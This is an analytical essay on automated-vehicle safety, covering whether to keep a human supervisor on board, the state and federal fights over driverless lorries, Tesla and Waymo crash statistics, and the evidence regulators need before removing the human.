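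Crashes caused by the person matter more as the machine improves, because the person has fewer crashes to prevent. The person prevents *ch* crashes per million miles and causes *i*, so keeping them in the loop improves safety only if *ch* is greater than *i*. If the system mishandles one hazard per million miles and the person catches half, the person prevents one crash every two million miles. Causing crashes at the same rate would cancel that benefit.

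#### Taking the person out

A vehicle without a supervisor has to recover from its own mistakes, for instance by braking or pulling over. If it resolves a share *m* of the hazards it mishandles, its crash rate is *h*(1 − *m*), which is lower than the supervised rate whenever *m* is greater than *c* − *i*/*h*. The improved system would be safer alone if it resolved more than 80% of these hazards, or more than 75% if the supervisor caused 0.5 crashes per million miles.

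That comparison is slightly unfair to the supervisor, because a vehicle can have both a supervisor and the ability to rescue itself. Suppose the improved system resolves nine of its ten mistakes, leaving one crash per million miles. A person who prevented half of the remaining crashes and caused few others would still make the vehicle safer. A good fallback alone therefore does not justify removing the person. The company also has to show that the person would prevent very few of the remaining crashes, or would cause about as many as they prevented.

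An automated fallback may often be able to take the place of a human supervisor. The hazards that neither the driving software nor its fallback can handle are the rarest ones, and a supervisor who hasn't had to act for months is unlikely to be ready for them. This is a prediction about how people will perform, so companies should test it before they rely on it.

### What it costs to wait

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American think tank RAND estimated how many lives could be lost by delaying the introduction of automated cars. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined for the United States.

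| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars cover 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this pair of futures, waiting led to about 520,000 more deaths. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run in any of the 500 futures, and at best the two policies led to about the same number.

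Almost all the gain comes later, when the cars are much better and much more common. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and if cars that were 10% safer had covered 1% of the miles that year, they would have prevented roughly 37 of those deaths. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster once many of them are on the road. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that they would improve quickly without wide deployment.

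These are assumptions that the user of the model supplies. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the model does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said that this did not influence the work.

The study is a strong argument against waiting for near-perfection, but a much weaker one against keeping a person on board. Kalra and Groves assume that the cars are safer than the average driver when they go on sale, so their results don't support removing the person from a vehicle that is worse than a human driver or whose safety is unknown. Kalra also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

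Waiting in the RAND study also differs from supervision because it keeps the cars off the market altogether. A supervised lorry can still carry freight and record the situations it meets, so its software can keep improving. Supervision does slow the fleet's growth, because wages make each mile more expensive. But this delay should lead to fewer deaths than RAND estimated, provided that the supervised vehicles are safe.

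#### People who never agreed to the trial

Early crashes can injure pedestrians and other drivers who had no say in taking the risk. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a writer on automated driving who compares road trials with drug trials and suspects that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths and injuries. *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) argues that companies have strong incentives to cut corners at the expense of other road users. Koopman told Congress that the technology might take five years to mature, or perhaps 25, and that permissive rules issued too soon would serve the industry rather than the public.

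Consent can't be an absolute requirement, since pedestrians don't consent to drunk drivers or learners either. If an automated vehicle is safer than the driver it replaces, the people around it have less reason to complain than before. But total harm can fall while the risk rises for some people, such as children at school-bus stops, and their parents could reasonably object. Companies should have to show that no such group is worse off before they cite the fall in total harm.

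Crashes can also set the technology back. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a fairly safe vehicle could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the right time to introduce the vehicles was probably when they were somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". When Cruise lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, Waymo kept expanding, although a series of deaths might stop other companies too.

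### Laws that would keep a person on board

The argument comes up most in disputes over heavy lorries. The Teamsters, a union representing many American lorry drivers, want the law to require a human operator. In Teamsters Local 455's *Colorado Teamsters Demand Statewide Referendum on Driverless Trucks* (2026), the driver Nate McCarty says that fully automated lorries would be disastrous for safety in the Rocky Mountains, where driving is already difficult, and would threaten thousands of livelihoods. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports a related objection from some transport campaigners, who say a federal bill would speed the arrival of untested vehicles.

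The industry answers that driverless lorries can save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, as Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*. The Office of Rep. Fong, in *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, puts the shortage at 80,000 drivers in 2021 and expects it to double by 2030. The industry also has a commercial reason to remove the driver. American rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a ten-hour rest, but one of Aurora's lorries can cover the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours without a rest stop, according to Jacobs in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. A lone supervisor would presumably have to rest too, which would remove most of that advantage.

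Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a bill requiring human operators in 2025, writing that driver error is the leading cause of accidents. McCarty told CBS News that this was unfair to professional drivers, who have a very safe record (*Coloradans could vote on requiring human operators in autonomous trucks*). The objection is reasonable, because the average driver in RAND's model includes teenagers and drunk drivers. A driverless lorry should have to be safer than the trained driver it replaces.

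The vetoed bill would have required a licensed driver to monitor the system and step in when necessary, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs* (2026). Monitoring an automated system on a long, quiet motorway is the kind of supervision people do worst. The law would preserve the driver's job, but its effect on safety would depend on how often the driver was still watching. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, and lawmakers should defend the requirement on those grounds, because safety won't justify it once the lorries drive well.

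#### Where the bills stand

A federal safety rule kept people in lorries almost by accident. It required warning signs on the road around a disabled lorry, so somebody had to be there to put them out (Reason, 2026). In autumn 2026 the federal agency that regulates lorries announced that driverless ones could use flashing beacons on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*.

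Congress has considered going further. In 2025 Representative Vince Fong introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), which would override state laws that require a person in an automated lorry. Fong then secured provisions on the subject in the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that a House committee passed by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Fong's office presents the bill as a federal framework over state human-driver laws. Another law firm is more cautious, and Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* expects it to override potentially "at least some" state and local rules. The full House never voted on it. The next Congress, which meets in January 2027, may revive it or start again, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*

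California's new rules go against the unions' demands by ending a ban on automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. The Teamsters sued several state agencies in early August 2026 to overturn the rules (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). Days later, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the first permits to test lorries in the state, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

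Other states are divided. Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights* describes the bills from early 2026, and its *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* covers Ohio's in November.

| State | Proposal | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | A referendum on requiring a human operator in lorries over 26,000 pounds | Failed in the House, spring 2026 |
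| Minnesota | Rival bills, including a required operator and a halt until a study is complete | In committee, April 2026 |
| Alabama | A human driver for oversized or overweight loads | Passed the Senate, April 2026 |
| Florida | A licensed operator in automated commercial vehicles, for goods or passengers | Introduced, early 2026 |
| New York | A human operator in automated lorries over 10,000 pounds | In committee, early 2026 |
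| Missouri | Permission for fully driverless cars and lorries | Passed the House, spring 2026 |
| Ohio | Permission for lorries with nobody inside | Expected to return in 2027 |

Ohio's bill would let a lorry drive itself with nobody inside, but a human driver who was inside while the system drove would have to watch the road and be ready to take control immediately. This is odd, because if the lorry is safe with nobody inside, the driver doesn't need to watch, and if it isn't, it shouldn't be running without a driver.

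The case for staff on board is stronger for buses, because part of it is unrelated to driving. The Traffic21 study found that automated buses were "highly likely" to need a qualified operator, partly because operators look after the passengers. An attendant could do that without supervising the software, as attendants do on London's Docklands trains.

Most of the argument about robotaxis is settled in cities where they already run without drivers. Washington, DC, still allows testing only with a safety driver, and unions there also worry about jobs. Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* reports that a council bill would open the way to driverless services by 2028, with a cap of 800 vehicles. The cap is sensible because it limits how many people a mistaken decision could harm.

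### Aurora's observer

Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. Within three weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora's chief executive explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that the truck maker PACCAR had asked for this because its vehicles contained prototype parts. An observer who had ridden in the back on some trips moved to the front. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the lorry and that Aurora was confident it didn't need an observer. PACCAR declined to comment, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025).

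If Urmson's description is right, the observer caught no mistakes, so *c* was zero and the lorry was exactly as safe as it would have been with an empty seat. In that case, the safety argument gives no reason to have an observer on board. But Transport Topics' *Aurora Reverses Course, Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* reported that the observer would be able to intervene if needed. If so, *c* may have been above zero, which would mean the observers deserve part of the credit for Aurora's record.

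The difference matters because Aurora counts trips with an observer in the cab as driverless. It had logged nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, many of them on such trips. Those miles are evidence of how the software drives on its own only if the observers never touched the controls. Aurora says they did not interact with the lorry in driverless mode, and it could support this by publishing the control records. Even then, 440,000 miles would be far too few to establish how often such lorries kill people.

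PACCAR's request is hard to interpret, because an observer who must not operate the lorry can't do anything about a faulty part at 65 mph. Perhaps PACCAR expected the observer to break that rule in an emergency, or wanted somebody there if the lorry broke down. Either way, the observer risked becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for a crash even though Aurora had told them not to drive the lorry.

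Whether a person sat in the cab of Aurora's lorries depended partly on the manufacturer. In July 2026 Aurora launched lorries with nobody at the wheel, as Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. It had completed its safety case for them, but it had also switched to lorries made by International. PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved running theirs without an observer, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*.

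On some trips an Aurora employee still rides in the back to give feedback and help with breakdowns. The company is arranging for outside repair firms to take over the roadside work.

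## The evidence needed before the human is removed

Aurora completed its own safety case before it ran lorries with nobody at the wheel. To check such a decision, outsiders need to know what the vehicle is claimed to be safer than and how much driving supports that claim.

### Safer than which driver

Most published comparisons use the average driver as the benchmark, meaning everyone who drives in the same area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, calls this the "status quo" question. The answer gives a city a rough estimate of how its crashes would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary cars.

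Lawmakers have tended to ask for more than average human driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to "careful and competent" human drivers. The UN rules of June 2026 require safety at least equal to that of a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). This standard is harder to apply, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober, rested and attentive. Scanlon and colleagues describe one attempt to use studies of everyday driving to estimate how much lower a "model driver's" crash rate would be.

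A third benchmark is the same vehicle with a good supervisor on board. It is the most relevant to deciding whether to remove the supervisor, but outsiders can't calculate it for Waymo because the company publishes its mileage only for cars with no human driver.

This choice can reverse the conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared crashes serious enough to be reported to the police. The last column below adds a hypothetical careful driver who crashes half as often as the average driver.

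| Crashes per million miles, 2021–2024 | Waymo, driverless | Average driver | Invented careful driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 2.32 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 2.01 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.74 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 2.03 |

In San Francisco, Waymo does better than the average driver but worse than a careful one. The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

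### How many miles a clean record needs

Suppose crashes of a given kind happen independently, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). By the usual 95% standard, a rate is too high to be believable if this chance is below 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so after *n* miles without such a crash, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

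In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, that would take about 12 and a half years. If one person died along the way, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers.

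Less severe crashes are more common, so a company can learn about them sooner. The human rates in the first three rows come from Waymo, which calculates them for the streets where it operates. The last row uses the national rate for 2024, from Scanlon and colleagues.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
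| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

### Tesla's 3.11 million miles

Tesla's October 2026 safety report covers 3.11 million driverless miles since 22 January in six cities in Texas and Florida. It lists no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, or about 2.9 per million miles.

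Dividing 3 by 3.11 million gives an upper bound of 0.96 injury crashes per million miles. If Tesla's estimate for human drivers is fair, this is good evidence that its cars injure people less often than the average driver does. The report is much less informative about pedestrians and cyclists. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had an average of just over 0.5 collisions with them over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none more than half the time. The upper bound for deaths is 96 per 100 million miles, or 80 times the national rate, so the record provides no useful evidence about deaths.

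If the estimate for human drivers is more than about three times too high, the result no longer passes the 95% test. Low speeds could explain part of such an error, because people driving on slow streets also injure each other less often. According to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), the service ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in early September, which left out the late-night hours when human crash rates are generally higher. Less than 4% of the miles were driven in rain.

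Tesla also left out the San Francisco Bay Area, where California still requires a safety driver, and the miles its cars drove elsewhere with safety monitors. Those exclusions are right for a test of driverless operation. But a company will naturally remove the monitor first where its cars already do well, so the driverless miles are probably easier than the rest. Before most of the monitors left, Fortune (2026) reported that the fleet crashed at eight times the human rate on average. That figure counts crashes of all kinds, so it can't be compared directly with a record of injuries.

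Tesla's cars did crash during the period, including three times while a remote operator was driving. On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether the total includes supervised driving. Until Tesla reports any supervised miles separately, nobody can use the new figure in the formula.

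### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo has driven far enough for a more informative comparison with human drivers, but their crash counts are hard to compare. For years, companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while people often don't call the police even after an injury. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

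Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

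Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, five times as many. Waymo counts crashes in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, and adjusts the crash rate for human drivers to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to account for unreported injury crashes.

| Type of crash | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) | Waymo: its injury crashes, and the number expected of human drivers |
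|---|---|---|
| All types | 32% (25–40%) | About 180, and 1,020 |
| Side impact or junction | 39% (26–59%) | 15, and 404 |
| Front to rear | 30% (19–47%) | 88, and 169 |
| One vehicle only | 15% (6–40%) | 2, and 72 |
| Pedestrian | 24% (3–169%) | 7, and 93 |
| Cyclist | 119% (38–369%) | 9, and 65 |

The two sets of crash types don't match exactly, but the pattern is similar. The cars rarely crash on their own or at junctions, and they seldom run into the vehicle ahead, but other drivers still run into them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower than the human rate, though the interval around that estimate just includes no difference.

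Fifty million miles of driving can settle little about rare crashes. The data in Teoh et al. include only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, so the intervals for both groups are wide. Waymo's larger sample suggests a real reduction in crashes for both groups.

Companies other than Waymo don't publish enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, a method that can include every company that files federal reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The method can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do, and Waymo's crashes dominate the data.

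#### Deaths

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers, or about three crashes instead of 58. So few crashes make the estimate uncertain, but a standard 95% interval still puts the reduction between 85% and 99%.

Waymo's record on deaths alone is harder to judge. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's mileage. Waymo vehicles have been involved in at least two. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and died after a passing car hit him, according to *Data* (2026), an Arizona news report.

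If those are the only two, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would do this well about 6% of the time. That is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to test deaths separately. Its mileage is very close to RAND's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

### Objections to the Waymo comparison

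#### Empty cars and old cars

About half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, whereas a car with a human driver always has someone in it who could be hurt. Jang found that human drivers' crashes were more likely to injure someone, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. This weakens comparisons based on injuries. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction.

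Another objection is that new cars full of sensors should be safer than a human-driven fleet that includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who think the comparison mainly shows how well emergency braking works. Waymo responds with insurance data covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, close to the 92% reduction against cars of all ages. Emergency braking also does little to prevent crashes at junctions, where Waymo's reduction is largest.

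The average driver is not the right benchmark. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe", because the human rate includes crashes by impaired and aggressive drivers.

#### Company authorship

Waymo chooses which outcomes to measure, supplies the mileage and writes the crash descriptions. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a company with plenty of data could wait for a favourable result and publish only that one. They recommend publishing benchmarks before the miles accumulate, and Waymo has done this for several outcomes, including fatal crashes. It also lets anyone download the data behind its results.

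The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is the best check so far, because they don't work for Waymo and used a different method. In February 2026, before the study came out, the transport researcher David Zipper wrote that nobody knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one, as Fortune (2026) reported. That doubt is now hard to maintain for Waymo on city streets. But the study still depended on the company's mileage and its descriptions of crashes. Jang found that 18% of the reported crashes with an airbag deployment had descriptions that didn't mention the deployment.

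*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing crashes per mile is fair only if the roads, conditions and places also match. Both Waymo comparisons exclude freeways, so they don't support putting its cars back on freeways in California. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

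#### Violations without a crash

Crash rates leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or blocking an ambulance. A Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to The Verge Today (2026). Philip Koopman argues that companies' safety dashboards can work as public relations that plays down such events, according to Infobae. Tesla's clean record has the same limit. NHTSA is examining reports that the company's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, which a crash rate doesn't measure.

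This objection is sound, and more miles of driving won't resolve it. Violations matter partly because they reveal a risk before anyone is hurt, but they also cause harm directly when they delay an ambulance. Regulators would have to collect records of violations separately and count how often the cars encountered situations where each violation could occur.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road between stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

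Waymo said that its car had slowed to less than 6 mph before it hit her. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times as much energy. This is plausible, because under hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, braking about 0.3 seconds later than the software would produce that difference in impact speed. Many attentive people would be at least that much slower.

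But in the model, the human driver is going as fast as the Waymo when the girl appears. Braking distance depends on the square of speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15², or 225. So if the Waymo had been going 15 mph at the same point, and had reacted as quickly and braked as hard, it would have stopped just short of her. By a similar calculation, a person driving at 12 mph would probably have stopped in time too, even with the slower reaction.

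The Waymo was within the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet before the impact. Children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a federal inquiry, asks whether the car showed "appropriate caution" in those circumstances. A careful driver might have slowed down before there was anything to react to, so the Waymo may have done better than an attentive driver at the same speed but worse than a careful one. Neither agency has reached a conclusion.

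### Permits in stages

California's DMV requires companies to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before they can apply to deploy. A separate agency, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses them to carry passengers. Tesla still has a person on board in the Bay Area because it has not completed these stages.

The rules the DMV proposed in 2025 would require at least 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. By the 3/*n* bound, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that a car has fewer than 60 injury crashes per million miles, which is about 16 times the human average in Waymo's cities. A minimum like this can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver, though it can expose a very bad system.

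Staged permits are useful mainly because they limit how many people a mistake can affect while evidence accumulates. They also let the state reverse a decision, as it did when it took Waymo off the freeways. Other states, such as Texas, have let companies remove the person in fewer steps.

Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the federal government does not approve the vehicles before they go on sale. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. As a result, federal scrutiny of automated driving often begins only after something has gone wrong on the road.

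### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN forum adopted its rules in two forms on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries that rely on manufacturers to certify their own. Both ask for four main kinds of evidence:

- **A safety management system.** The manufacturer shows that it has people and procedures for finding hazards, fixing them and controlling changes to the software.
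- **A safety case.** It sets out why the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its design domain, with evidence for each step of the argument.
- **Tests.** These take place in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible.
- **Monitoring in service.** The manufacturer keeps collecting data after the launch and reports safety problems to the authorities.

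The rules cover vehicles with and without a fallback user. According to the UN's preparatory guidelines from 2024, a system with a fallback user can ask that person to take over, but must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition if the handover fails. A system without one must go straight to a minimal risk condition. This addresses much of Koopman's objection to SAE International's definition of Level 3, which doesn't require the car to stop.

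The safety case for a vehicle with a fallback user also needs evidence of how quickly and how well ordinary owners take over, including those who haven't done so for months. The maker of a robotaxi doesn't need this evidence, but has to show that the car can always reach safety on its own and that any remote staff can keep up with its requests for help.

China and the United States both endorsed the UN rules but are using them differently. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's delegate said the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. The United States committed to much less, with its delegate saying that it would publish the draft for public comment.

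### Safety cases and pass marks

The UN rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. This is sensible because no list of tests can cover everything a car will meet in a city, and a manufacturer can tune its software to pass a list known in advance. In a safety case, the company must state which hazards it has considered and why it thinks it has dealt with them. The safety case can also cover matters that driving tests do not, such as how many remote assistants are on duty.

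A weakness of the safety case is that the company writes it. A reviewer has to notice what is missing, which takes expertise and access to the company's data. Two reviewers may also disagree about whether a risk is "unreasonable". Waymo had a safety case when its cars began to pass stopped school buses in Austin, but whatever it contained about school buses didn't prevent the problem.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes a two-part driving test. The first part checks individual skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. The second estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic where the human drivers make realistic mistakes. This estimate depends on how well the simulation reproduces those mistakes, and it assumes that crashes rise in proportion to how often human drivers make mistakes.

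*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware.Universe, a freely available driving system, passed only 6 of the 14 skills in simulation, though it made the right decision at the traffic light every time. A regulator could refuse a permit based on such a result without having to argue about what "unreasonable" means.

Testing a single skill also takes far fewer miles. A car may drive many thousands of miles between stopped school buses, but a tester can present it with one every few minutes. The 3/*n* bound works for encounters as well as miles, so 300 varied encounters without a failure would show a failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 would show one below 0.1%. These rates apply to real roads only if the staged encounters reproduce the conditions that matter, including bad light, partly hidden stop arms and wrong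 answers from remote staff.

Regulators should therefore ask for both a safety case and tests with fixed pass marks. The safety case is needed for hazards that nobody has yet turned into a test, and the tests suit well-known hazards such as school buses, roadworks, emergency vehicles and children near schools. The pass mark should match a careful driver, because the average driver's lapses don't justify accepting the same lapses from software.

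The company would have to pass again whenever it changed the software. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions, and Waymo says that separating them would leave too little data for each. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on safety, but a good average over old versions can't show that a car running the next update will still stop for a school bus.
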